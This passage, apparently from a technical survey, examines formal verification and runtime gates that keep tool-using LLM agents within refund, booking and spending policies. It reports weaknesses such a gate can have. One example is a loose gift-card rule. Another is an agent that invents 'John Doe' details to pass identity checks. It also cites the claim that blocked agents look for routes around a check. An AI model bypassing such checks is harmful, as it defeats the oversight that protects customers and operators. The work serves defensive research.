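*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) also uses Z3 to check each call, but a language model supplies the facts by reading the conversation and filling in the variables that the policy mentions. When Z3 rejects a call, it returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of statements that cannot all be true together. The agent receives this core as an explanation and gets up to three attempts to revise its plan.

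The solver's reasoning is sound, but a language model can misread a conversation. If the model recorded Mia's claim that she paid by PayPal as fact, the gate would approve the refund. If the model left a variable blank, the solver could assign it a value that allows the agent's action.

On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, about half of a GPT-4.1 agent's database changes were invalid without the gate. With the gate, 29 percent were still invalid, and the agent made fewer correct changes. Overall success stayed about the same but became more consistent across repeated runs. Some of the remaining errors may be changes that the policy allows but the task did not call for. Others may come from the encoding, which was hard to get right. An early version allowed customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid them from cancelling later, so the solver approved late cancellations.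 Winston and colleagues had to find and repair such gaps by hand.

### Putting the constraint into the plan

If a gate only refuses actions, the agent has to find an alternative itself. Two systems try to produce agents that have fewer actions refused.

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the agent as a Dafny program. The program calls a second language model at certain points, and the output of each call must meet a contract. The program tries up to five times to get an output that does, passing the conditions that failed into the next attempt. If all five attempts fail, it uses a fallback output that Dafny has proved to meet the contract. The proof therefore holds whatever the second model produces, including after further training.

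For the customer-service tasks, the contract requires every tool call to pass Agent-C's checker. Because the two systems enforce rules with the same checker, any difference in success comes from the program around it. One component of the synthesised program detects repeated actions. Another responds to a refusal by supplying whatever the tool requires first, which for a refund would be the lookup.

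*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies a plan for each task before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a flowchart of tool calls and conditions. Dafny checks that each call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight looks up the booking, checks that the customer made it within 24 hours, and cancels. Dafny rejects the plan because it never checks whether the customer has already flown, and the planner has to repair it within eight retries.

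The agent may still depart from the plan, so a monitor checks every call. All the facts are filled in by then, so ordinary code can evaluate each rule against the record without a solver. If the monitor refuses a call, the agent sees which steps of the plan remain. The plan can also contain steps that have to happen later. One rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The monitor cannot force the agent to do that, but Dafny can reject any plan that omits the reading.

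### Permission engines in commercial products

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, can check tool calls against policies written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. Each policy permits or forbids certain requests under stated conditions. Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

The payment rule in the refund policy is easy to write in Cedar as a condition that the requested refund method match the original payment method. The identification rule is harder because Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier calls. The surrounding software has to record that a lookup returned the order's owner and include that fact in the request. Cedar does not verify this fact, so a bug in how the software records it would defeat even a correct policy.

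Because Cedar is this simple, a solver can analyse its policies before anyone uses them. Suppose an agent may refund up to 50 euros, its operator never wants it to refund more than 200, and a developer proposes raising the agent's limit to 150. The solver checks whether the new policy permits any request that exceeds the operator's maximum. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves that no such request exists. If the developer also dropped the condition that the amount is in euros, the solver would return a counterexample, such as a refund of 150 Kuwaiti dinars, which is worth more than 200 euros.

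NVIDIA has applied the same idea to OpenShell, its software for confining agents, to prove that a change in an agent's permissions stays within set limits. This helps because agents often need access that nobody foresaw, and a person approving requests one at a time may not notice what the permissions allow in combination.

### What the tests found

In the tests of Agent-C, SEVerA and Soteria, violations fell to zero and success usually rose. The table compares each model alone with the same model under the full system.

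| System | Model | Tasks | Runs that broke a rule | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 7.0% → 0 | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 30.0% → 0 | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Agent-C | Qwen3-8B | Shop | 76.5% → 0 | 11.3% → 42.1% |
| SEVerA | Qwen3-8B | Shop | 76.3% → 0 | 11.3% → 53.6% |
| SEVerA | Qwen3-8B | Airline | 68.4% → 0 | 13.2% → 52.6% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | Shop | 12.3% → 0 | 46.5% → 90.4% |
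| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 18.0% → 0 | 52.0% → 88.0% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6 | Files and terminal | 44.2% → 0 | 11.6% → 18.6% |

In the Agent-C and Soteria tests, a completed task counts as a success only if the agent broke no rule, so part of the rise comes from removing violations from tasks the agent could already finish. Some gains are also tiny, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain on the airline tasks, which amounts to less than one task out of 50. With the larger Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec's rules led to slightly more successes on the airline tasks than Agent-C did (38.7 against 35.8 percent), although the agent broke a rule in about a fifth of the AgentSpec runs.

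Agent-C's benefit was clearest when the customer was hostile. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer pursues something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of them without Agent-C, even though the policy was in its instructions, and in none with Agent-C. Newer models probably follow policies better, which would shrink the gap.

Most of the improvement in SEVerA's success rates came from searching for a good program rather than from the constraints. Banerjee and colleagues also tested a version in which the planner searched but did not know the policy. This version raised success to 49.4 percent on the shop tasks and 44.7 percent on the airline tasks, with violations in 10.3 and 25.5 percent of runs. Adding the constraints cut those violations to zero and raised success to 53.6 and 52.6 percent. The test sets contained 97 shop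 tasks and 38 airline tasks, so the constraints added about four successes in the first domain and three in the second. This is good evidence that the constraints did no harm, but weaker evidence that they steer the search towards better agents.

The abstract of Nguyen's *VerAct* reports the largest test, which covered 28,080 episodes with four language models and had 80.1 percent success and no violations. The model proposes actions and a symbolic checker decides on them. Guardrails based on generated code had only 15.4 percent success. Having language models verify their own actions made performance 41 percent worse, mainly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. The system was motivated by violations of medication limits, financial thresholds and prerequisites. A symbolic checker can evaluate rules of this kind exactly, so the success rate may not carry over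 to vaguer policies.

#### Time and money

Checking an agent's actions adds little overhead. Wang and colleagues measured delays in milliseconds for AgentSpec, and He and colleagues found the overhead of their monitor negligible. The significant overhead comes from the extra text that the language model has to read and write when it revises a refused call or plans ahead.

An ordinary task took Qwen3-32B 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it. A shop task took Qwen3-8B 212 seconds with SEVerA, 235 with Agent-C, and 147 with neither. Soteria raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80 because it makes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On the file and terminal tasks, which need only one plan, it cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

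Enforcing constraints can also reduce how many harmless tasks an agent completes. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot, with hazardous instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. The rules stopped every hazardous task in all ten categories, but success on harmless tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the guarded version, a verifier checks each proposed action against the policy and gives a reason when it rejects one, and the agent has up to three attempts per turn. Agents completed at most 5.3 percent of tasks without any violation. The guarded agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, and this overhead is the "tax".

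The verifier in this study, however, is the same language model as the agent with a different prompt, not a solver, so nothing guarantees that its verdicts are right. After three rejections in a row, the system runs the last proposal anyway, though this happened in only 28 episodes and barely changed the results.

The unguarded agents completed about as few tasks as the guarded ones. Without a verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2 percent of the shop tasks, none of them safely. With the policy verifier, it completed 21.5 percent, including 0.6 percentage points completed safely. Episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7 percent of the time, compared with 21.3 percent for episodes with neither and 7.7 percent for episodes with both. The verifier left nearly all completions unsafe while at least doubling token use.

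Most of the violations involved identifiers, such as a customer or order number, that the agent had not obtained from the database. Sah and colleagues found such a violation in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's shop episodes, yet report that the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of the model's non-compliant proposals there. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the verifier and the later audit applied different standards. The audit's definition is broad and, read literally, could include an order number that the customer typed in.

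Sah and colleagues report that in nearly 85 percent of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and looped or stalled until it ran out of turns. Dantas and colleagues instead take the study to show that a blocked agent will look for another route to its goal that bypasses the check. Either way, it makes sense for the system to help produce a safe new plan after a refusal, as Dantas and colleagues recommend, instead of just blocking.

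### Why the results differ

Model size cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than either model in the verifier tax study, yet its success on shop tasks nearly quadrupled under Agent-C. The simulated customers also differed, which could matter because a confused customer can make any agent fail a task. Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the customer, while Sah and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters.

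Knowing the policy is not enough either, since the agents in the verifier tax study had it in their instructions. Whether the policy shapes the plan seems to matter more. He and colleagues have the most direct evidence for this. With verified plans but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62 percent of the airline tasks, but only 38 percent without a violation. When they added the monitor, it still completed 62 percent, with no violations. The monitor's refusals did not lower the overall completion rate, presumably because the agent could return to a plan that worked. They did not test the monitor without a plan, so the experiment cannot show how much the plan contributed to the recovery. AgentSpec, which had no such plan, is a rough comparison. With it, the same model completed 50 percent of the tasks, and 36 percent without a violation.

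The form of the feedback probably matters too. When agents in the verifier tax study got stuck, the verifier had given the same reason three times in a row. Agent-C removes the rejected call from the text and makes the model less likely to repeat it. SEVerA passes on the exact conditions that failed. In a separate test, where the agent had to annotate programs so that Dafny could verify them, the success rate was 97.0 percent with this feedback and 88.8 percent with simple retries.

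Long tasks are still a problem. Without Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 percent of the file and terminal tasks, but only 11.6 percent without breaking a rule. Soteria raised compliant completions to 18.6 percent, but the agent finished over a third fewer tasks in total. Whether the added compliance justifies that loss depends on whether the rules were worth having. Some users would rather have the extra finished tasks than enforce a rule about reading a file back after writing it.

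### Which violations are zero?

When an evaluation counts violations using the same rules that the gate enforces, a correct gate always scores zero. That score shows that the software works and that no call bypassed it, but not whether any rules are missing. He and colleagues wrote between 24 and 41 formulas for each set of tasks, then corrected some and added missing ones while auditing the results. Before these changes, a run could break the airline's policy and still count as compliant.

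Agent-C's refund rule is looser than the shop's policy, which allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues encode the second option by testing whether the name of the payment method contains the text "gift_card", and they call the formula a faithful translation. But the formula does not test whether the gift card exists or belongs to the customer. A refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy it, and could go through unless the refund tool itself checks the card.

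The refund formula in this section has another gap, because it treats any lookup that returns the order's owner as identification. If an agent's guess happened to match the owner, the solver would approve the refund even though the customer had proved nothing. In one episode that Sah and colleagues describe, a customer is reluctant to share personal details and wants another way to verify. The agent calls the lookup tool with an invented name, John Doe, and the postcode 12345. The tool accepts them, the agent gets into an account, and the benchmark records a success. Sah and colleagues propose having a program check that every identifier in a call appeared earlier in the session, which would have stopped this lookup.

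Rules can also be too strict, and counting violations won't reveal this. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests automatically generated verifiers, describes five for banking tasks that reject permitted tool calls. Two omitted a harmless read-only tool from the list of allowed operations, so they failed agents for looking up a customer's past disputes. The verifiers' own tests could not expose the mistake because they never used that tool.

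## Must the model of the domain be complete?

No, a domain model can leave out almost everything, as long as it includes every effect that can change what the constraint concerns. The model of the office card had two numbers, the total charged and the total on hold. It could safely leave out the chairs, the delivery dates and the agent's reasons for buying, because the sum on the card doesn't depend on them. The sum does depend on tips, fees and currency conversions, so if the model omits one that can occur, the proof doesn't apply to the real card.

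The constraint determines which effects matter. Suppose the card's owner adds a rule that no money may go to sellers outside the European Union. The model must now include each seller's country and every event that can change the seller, such as a marketplace passing a paid order on to another shop.

### Coverage

Ciliberto and colleagues define coverage by comparing two relations. One is the tool model D, which lists the states s′ that a call with input i may pass through from state s. The other relation, E, describes reality. E(i, s, s′) is true if running the tool on i from s can in fact lead to s′, whether through the tool's own action, a service's reply or an outside change during the call. Coverage is the condition that, for every tool, every input i and all states s and s′:

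> Ξ(i, s) ∧ E(i, s, s′) → D(i, s, s′)

Ξ(i, s) means that the model lists at least one outcome for the call. The gate refuses any call with no listed outcomes, so the model doesn't need to cover those calls. For every other call, the model must include every outcome that can happen. The implication goes only one way, so D may also contain outcomes that never happen. Computer scientists call such a model an over-approximation.

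Nobody has to write E down, because the gate never uses it and its builders need only a good reason to believe that D contains it. Finding such a reason is often much easier than predicting what will happen. For example, one can know that a shop will never collect more than the amount on hold without knowing when, or even whether, it will collect.

The model also has to include states that exist only during a call. For example, a hotel's booking system might place a deposit of 200 euros on the card and release it a minute later, before the call returns. During that minute, the deposit uses up part of the budget.

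### A fee of two euros

Suppose the agent has committed 1,900 euros of its 2,000-euro budget and wants to pay 100. In the model of the payment tool, the payment either fails and the total stays at 1,900, or succeeds and the total becomes 2,000. Both outcomes are within the budget, so the agent can prove the call safe, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. The payment service then adds a 2 percent fee that the model omits, which brings the total to 2,002 euros and exceeds the budget.

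Every step of the proof is valid, but the coverage assumption was false because the model doesn't contain 2,002, which is a real outcome.

One repair is to add a maximum fee to the model. If a payment of a euros can raise the total by up to 1.02 × a, the agent can no longer prove that a payment of 100 euros is safe, but it can still prove that a payment of 98 euros is. Allowing for higher fees makes the model more cautious but leaves the agent less to spend.

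| Highest fee in the model | Largest provable payment (whole euros) | Total if the real fee is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2,002.00 |
| 2% | 98 | 1,999.96 |
| 10% | 90 | 1,991.80 |
| 100% | 50 | 1,951.00 |
| No upper limit | 0 | 1,900.00 |

The bottom row shows the effect of excess caution. A model that allows every conceivable outcome satisfies coverage automatically, without anyone investigating how the payment service works. But one of those outcomes always breaks the budget, so the statement the agent has to prove is false for every payment. If the model also lets unlimited charges arrive while the agent is idle, nobody can prove that waiting is safe, and under PC2 the contract cannot start. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that covering everything can make a system useless for its purpose. The hard part of modelling is finding a bound that is true and also tight enough to let the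 agent do its work.

The other repair changes the payment service instead of the model. Some providers issue single-use virtual cards with a spending limit. If the limit is 100 euros including fees, the provider declines a charge of 102, so the original model, in which the total rises by at most 100, is correct. A payment may fail as a result, and the model is correct only if the provider applies the limit. If a provider allows charges slightly above the limit, the gate has to count the limit plus that tolerance.

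I would choose the cap where a provider offers one, because it still protects the budget if fees change. Suppose the service raises its fee to 3 percent without notice. An agent whose model assumes a maximum of 2 percent would still allow a payment of 98 euros, which now costs 100.94 and takes the total to 2,000.94. With a cap of 100 euros, the provider declines that payment, so the agent has to handle a failed purchase but stays within its budget.

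### Records that stay true

So far the state has been the true total. If a gate instead keeps its own ledger, the fee causes a different failure. After the payment, the ledger shows 2,000 euros, but the card provider's records show 2,002. Every state of the ledger is in the model, so coverage is satisfied, and the ledger also meets the constraint. The card is still over budget, because the ledger no longer matches the true total.

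Fidelity rules this out. Ciliberto and colleagues write w for the configuration of the world, including the actual charges, and ρ(w, s) for the claim that the state s is a valid description of w. Ê(i, w, s, w′, s′) means that a call with input i can take the world and the state together from (w, s) to (w′, s′). Fidelity requires that:

> ρ(w, s) ∧ Ξ(i, s) ∧ Ê(i, w, s, w′, s′) → ρ(w′, s′)

If the description is valid when a call begins, it stays valid throughout the call, whatever the tool and the outside world do. The same must be true of the control steps between calls. The description must also be valid when the contract starts, so the control routine has to take a reading of the world before activating the contract.

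The difficulty depends on what the records mean. In one of the paper's examples, an agent manages a small portfolio. It reads and sends email, edits files, reads and publishes posts on a social network, fetches quotes from a market-data service, queries a database of past transactions and places orders with a broker. The agent controls only part of this environment. New mail arrives, share prices change, other programs write to the database, and the broker may fill an order long after the agent placed it.

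Suppose the agent fetches a quote of 50 euros for a share at 10:00. The record "the share costs 50 euros" may be false a second later, whereas "at 10:00 the service reported a price of 50 euros" stays true whatever happens next. Only the second, weaker record satisfies fidelity without an assumption about the market, but it supports weaker proofs, and the agent cannot conclude from it that ten shares will cost 500 euros. For a spending limit, the state therefore records each pending order at its maximum cost. If the agent has told the broker to pay no more than 52 euros a share, an order for ten shares counts as 520 euros, plus any fees.

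The agent's other records need similar care. The list of sent messages is a valid description if it includes every message that left the mailbox. A copy of a file shows what the file contained when the agent read it, but another program may have edited the file since. An empty mailbox shows that no message is waiting only if the mail service keeps every message until the agent has processed it.

A hotel's confirmation raises the same issue. The gate can check that the confirmation came from the booking service, but a genuine message can still be wrong, and the hotel can cancel later. If it does, it remains true that the service confirmed the room on Monday, but the hotel is no longer holding it. A proof that assumes the hotel is holding the room needs a commitment from the hotel, usually one with an expiry time, and can use that commitment only until it expires.

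#### Record first, then pay

Fidelity can also fail because a program does things in the wrong order. Suppose the gate adds a payment to its ledger only when a receipt arrives. With 1,900 euros already committed, the agent pays 100 and the merchant charges the card, but the network loses the receipt and the attempt times out. A timeout doesn't establish that the payment failed, but the ledger still shows 1,900, so the gate accepts a second attempt and the total reaches 2,100 euros.

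In Ciliberto and colleagues' payment ledger, the gate writes an entry with an identifier, a payee and a limit before it sends the instruction to the provider. A retry uses the same identifier, so the provider treats it as the same payment. If the message never arrives, the ledger overstates spending, which is the safer error.

### From compliant records to a safe world

Let Safe(w) be the protection the parties want in the world, for instance that the actual charges never exceed 2,000 euros. The last link is the formal part of adequacy, where C is the constraint on the records:

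> ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) → Safe(w)

By the earlier theorem, C(s) holds at every instant from the start of the contract to its close. Fidelity implies that ρ(w, s) also holds at every instant, by induction over the agent's calls and the control steps. By adequacy, the two together imply Safe(w). No proof can settle whether Safe expresses what the parties meant.

The ledger is a valid description if a ≤ u ≤ r for every payment, where a is the amount charged, u is the limit the provider has issued and r is the amount reserved in the ledger. In this example, the gate has recorded the order for paper but has not yet sent it.

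| Payment | Charged (a) | Limit issued (u) | Reserved (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 1,480 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Lamps | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Paper | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,480 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Since a ≤ r in each row, the total charged is at most the total reserved, which the gate keeps at or below 2,000. The charges can therefore never exceed the budget, no matter which merchants collect or when, even after the contract ends. If the gate shuts down on Friday and the lamp shop charges the card on Monday, Friday's reservation already covers the charge. The ledger never lowers an entry, so a little of the budget goes unused. For example, the agent cannot spend the 20 euros it saved when it bought the desk.

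The inequalities hold as long as two conditions are met. First, only the gate's own routines can send payment instructions, and they must record each instruction before sending it. Second, the provider must never charge more than an instruction's limit or accept a charge without an instruction. An engineer can verify the routines and keep the payment credentials where the agent cannot access them. The second condition depends on another company's system, so the parties have to get evidence that it holds or accept the risk.

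### Do such models exist for open environments?

There is a long-running dispute about how far this approach can go. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a research programme that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification with respect to the world model. This guarantee may be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. In this programme, the world model need not be "complete", but it should include all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, with a conservative over-approximation where feasible.

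Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names Andrew Dickson's essay on the limitations of formal verification and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive critiques. Sceptics argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules to use in proofs, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive a strong guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds says that one kind of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

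I think this objection is right about cells but mostly wrong about payment cards. Ciliberto and colleagues draw on a distinction between fitting a model to an existing system and building a system to fit a model. A microbiologist can only fit a model to the cell, but the engineers of a payment service can write a cap into the software. If the service then breaks the cap, they can fix the service and keep the model. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours formally verified software, but doubts that it can replace other work on AI safety or compete with generally capable AI.

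Foster describes agents as working in open environments, where nobody has a complete model of the task in advance and the agent has to find out as it goes what a tool will do and whether an action is reversible. The agent needs this knowledge to succeed, but the gate can work with much less, so Foster's description doesn't support the sceptics. Foster accordingly recommends enforcing important invariants in a small trusted mechanism outside the part of the system that generates plans.

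Engineers can also model the mailbox, the broker and the payment service separately, and prove coverage and fidelity for each, instead of describing everything the agent can reach in a single model. Ciliberto and colleagues show that these results combine if using one service changes another only in ways the other's model already allows while that service waits. For instance, a merchant may collect an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment model has to include such charges. They also sort outside changes by what somebody can promise about them.

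| What somebody can promise | Example | What the contract has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No outsider changes it | The gate's register of payments | Rely on it directly |
| It only grows | A log of a service's replies | Rely only on facts about the past |
| It changes within an agreed limit | Withdrawals by other account holders | Keep room for the largest withdrawals |
| It changes at a limited rate | Charges for a metered service | Keep a margin and act before it runs out |
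| It holds until a stated time | A temporary hotel reservation | Finish, renew or release it in time |
| Nothing | A flight that the airline may cancel | Have a permitted next step for every outcome |

For the card, the ledger's model is sound under its two conditions and lets the agent commit the whole budget. It therefore goes too far to call the claim that sound over-approximations are feasible without being vacuous "risible", as a commenter on Ammann's post did. Runtime monitoring is still useful because the guarantee is conditional, and monitoring is one way to discover that a condition has failed. This answers the same commenter's argument that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

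#### Where the objection still bites

Another commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Some constraints don't require one. The proof that the travel agency's agent sends the passport only to the consulate holds whatever emails people write, including fraudulent ones. But a constraint such as "never mislead the customer" concerns what people come to believe. If the model allows every possible reaction to a message, every message misleads some possible customer, so the agent can never send one. A tighter model would require a theory of how people interpret messages, and I know of none that would support a proof.

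Similarly, in a market, capping the price of each order is enough to limit spending, but there is no guarantee that the agent can later sell what it bought at any particular price.

A third-party service's specification is not evidence that its software follows it. Ciliberto and colleagues cite studies that found failures in verified systems, both in their specifications and in their interactions with unverified components. Testing can narrow the gap between specification and software. Cedar's developers, for example, proved properties of a model of the permission language and then tested whether the production software agreed with the model. Such tests can reveal disagreements but cannot rule them out in untested cases.

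Updates are the most awkward problem, because a model can be right when somebody checks it and wrong a week later. When the payment fee rises to 3 percent, for example, the proof remains valid and the checker keeps accepting calls, since neither uses the provider's price list. PC2 addresses this by recording which contracts rely on which promises and who is responsible for each promise. When a provider announces a change, the parties can look up which contracts need review. This does not catch changes that are unannounced or that nobody reads about.

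### Learned and statistical substitutes

Where nobody can supply a bound, researchers try to learn one from data. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), train a guardrail to predict where an agent's actions will lead and to take over before it is too late. The method defines a margin ℓ(s), the distance between the state and failure. For a budget, the margin is the budget minus the total in the shopping cart. The value of a situation is the smallest margin the agent would ever reach if it did its best from then on:

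> V = max over strategies of ( min over time of ℓ(s) )

If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The guardrail learns to estimate V for each proposed action and replaces any that look unsafe with its own. Because it predicts consequences instead of looking them up in a tool model, it needs no formal description of the domain. It does need a simulator to train in, and the simulator must reliably identify which outcomes are safe.

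The researchers tried this in a simulated online shop. The cart starts above the 50-dollar limit, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. One cart held seven items worth 469.89 dollars. An agent using the small open model Llama-3.1-8B removed several cheap items, kept one at 101.99 dollars, and checked out at 118.98. The guardrail removed a better set of items and finished at 40.94. Across eight starting carts, the guardrail succeeded in seven and the small models in four or five. GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best, also succeeded in seven with no special training.

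Eight carts are too few to say much about reliability. A one-line gate that refuses any checkout above 50 dollars would also have prevented every overspend, and this could be proved, provided that the shop allows the agent to leave without buying. The guardrail adds a way to finish the purchase, which is valuable and becomes essential where refusing to act is itself dangerous, as in driving.

In the driving tests, the guardrail tended to mistake dangerous actions for safe ones. In a simulation with obstacles, it correctly identified 99 percent of the actions from which it could still recover, but only 56 percent of those from which it could not. Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimates its ability to recover. An over-approximation can err only by counting safe situations as dangerous, whereas a learned predictor can also count dangerous situations as safe. A learned predictor can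 therefore be a useful planner if a proved gate checks its actions, but it is a poor replacement for the gate.

#### Bounds that weaken gradually

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose to replace yes-or-no guarantees with probabilities. Their paper is an argument for a design and reports no experiments. One layer checks the agent's plan against the user's intent and policies. Another checks whether current conditions are among those for which the system has been certified, and a third controls execution. If the layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then:

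> P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each layer works 99 percent of the time, the whole system is safe at least 97 percent of the time, even if the layers' failures are related. If each layer works only 90 percent of the time, that lower bound falls to 70 percent.

The paper argues that a yes-or-no guarantee for the whole system is ill-defined because language models behave randomly. That reason is weak, since havoc proofs already allow for randomness. Its other reason is that sensors are noisy and conditions change. This is again the problem of coverage and fidelity, where a probability may be the strongest guarantee anyone can justify.

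Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are difficult to estimate. Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent samples don't apply. The margins of error widen as the layers combine. If several layers use the same language model, one weakness may make them all fail together. Whenever the developer replaces the model, somebody has to estimate the probabilities again from new runs, whereas a havoc proof like Moon and Varshney's still holds without changes.

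The layer that checks current conditions would also be useful alongside a proof. For the office card, a program could compare the provider's records with the ledger every hour and stop new orders if any charge exceeds its reservation. It would detect a broken assumption only after a breach, but it could keep a two-euro breach from growing.

Bensalem and colleagues also want guarantees that weaken in proportion when an assumption fails slightly, instead of lapsing altogether. For the card, if the model allows a fee of 2 percent and the real fee is 3 percent, each payment exceeds what the gate counted by at most 1 percent of its amount. The payments total less than 2,000 euros, so the overspend is under 20 euros. This calculation is possible because the difference between the real fee and the modelled one is a number. Nobody has a comparable measure for plans written in ordinary language, where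 adding the word "not" may reverse a sentence's meaning even though rewording the whole sentence may leave it unchanged.

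## What does checking a bounded set of scenarios prove?

A bounded check proves that none of the scenarios it covers breaks the rule. Applying that result to other scenarios requires a further argument, which published work doesn't always include.

The office card shows how a bounded check can miss a fault. The first gate ignored holds, so it accepted any order that, added to the settled charges, came to at most 2,000 euros. Suppose an engineer checks this gate on every run of up to three steps, with orders of any size. The engineer will find no breach, because the shortest one takes four steps. The gate accepts an order of 2,000 euros, it accepts a second while the first is still on hold, and then each order settles in turn, which takes the charges over budget. If the engineer tries only small orders, the shortest breach takes even more steps.

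| Largest order tried | Orders needed | Steps in the shortest breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 euros | 2 | 4 |
| 500 euros | 5 | 10 |
| 100 euros | 21 | 42 |
| 1 euro | 2,001 | 4,002 |

A search of ten steps with orders of up to 100 euros would correctly report no violation, and the gate would still be broken.

### How the search works

TLC is a model checker for TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and steps. It begins with the initial state, computes every state that one step can lead to, and tests each against the invariants. TLC stores each new state to explore later in the same way, and discards any state it has already stored, because what can happen next depends only on the present state, not on how the system got there. The search ends when no unexplored states remain.

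*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Akarlar, 2025) applies TLC to an agent that sets prices for a simulated online shop. Each week, the language model GPT-4o proposes a percentage price change and an advertising budget, and a rule module called the Guardian repairs proposals that break the shop's rules. The price may rise by at most 50 percent a week or fall by at most 40, so the Guardian reduces a proposed rise of 60 percent to 50. The price is also capped at 150 dollars, with a floor that depends on the 50-dollar unit cost. The advertising budget may be at most 5,000 dollars a week and may grow by at most 1,000.

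In the TLA+ model, each proposal combines one of four price changes (−50, 0, +20 or +60 percent) with one of six advertising budgets (0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 5,000 dollars), and a run lasts 52 weeks. TLC generated 174,268,417 states, of which 7,639,419 were distinct, and found no violation. Akarlar calls this a proof that the Guardian maintains its invariants "across all possible states", whatever GPT-4o proposes.

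With 24 possible proposals a week, a year has 24⁵², or about 10⁷², possible histories. A few million states can cover all of them because different histories lead to the same state. If the price starts at 100 dollars, a rise of 20 percent and then a cut of 40 percent take it to 120 and then 72. The same changes in the opposite order take it to 60 and then 72. Histories also merge at the cap, since every rise that would pass 150 dollars ends at exactly 150.

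The totals fit this explanation. One initial state plus 24 successors for each of 7,261,184 states makes exactly 174,268,417. That leaves 378,235 distinct states without successors, presumably those of the final week. The Guardian's limits allow 55 pairs of this week's and last week's advertising budgets, and 378,235 is exactly 55 × 6,877. So the 10⁷² possible years appear to end in just 6,877 different prices, each combined with 55 pairs of budgets.

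### What the 24 proposals leave out

The search was exhaustive for its model, but the model includes only four price changes, and GPT-4o can propose others, such as a 10 percent cut. The −50 percent change can stand for every cut deeper than 40 percent, because the Guardian reduces them all to 40, and +60 can likewise stand for large rises. Between the Guardian's limits, the search tried only 0 and +20.

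The advertising budgets are a worse choice. A search tests a rule only if it includes a scenario that would break the rule if nothing enforced it. The largest budget is 5,000 dollars, which is also the cap, so no proposal in the search exceeds it. If a programmer deleted the cap from the Guardian, TLC would still find that advertising never costs more than 5,000 dollars.

Publishing such limits alongside the result is good practice. Mindburn used TLC to check a guardian for its own agents, and it says the check does not establish, among other things, that the policies are free of mistakes. It also says the model leaves out timing, concurrency and storage failures.

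### Three cases instead of 174 million states

For the price, a short proof covers everything the search left out. Let L be the floor and U the cap, with L ≤ U. Let x be the price after the Guardian has limited the proposed change to between −40 and +50 percent. The Guardian lowers x to U if it is above U, and then raises the result to L if it is below L. There are three cases:

- If x is above U, the new price is U, which is at least L.
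- If x is below L, the new price is L, which is at most U.
- Otherwise, the new price is x, which already lies between them.

The new price is therefore always between the floor and the cap. The proof holds for any proposal, current price and number of weeks, so it also covers a cut of 10 percent and the 53rd week. A similar argument works for advertising if the Guardian chooses the smallest of the proposed budget, last week's budget plus 1,000 dollars, and 5,000 dollars. So Akarlar's conclusion about the price range is correct for any proposal, but the search alone could not establish it.

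An SMT solver could check these cases automatically. Symbolic model checkers use the same idea, describing many states with one formula instead of listing them. *SMT-driven techniques for verifying distributed systems* (Kukovec, 2025) develops techniques for a symbolic checker for TLA+. Apalache is one such checker. Its developers write in a proposal to the Stellar Community Fund that, unlike TLC, it can handle very large or unbounded ranges of data. An Apalache model could allow any percentage price change instead of only the four, although ordinary searches would still stop after a fixed number of steps.

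### If the unit cost changes

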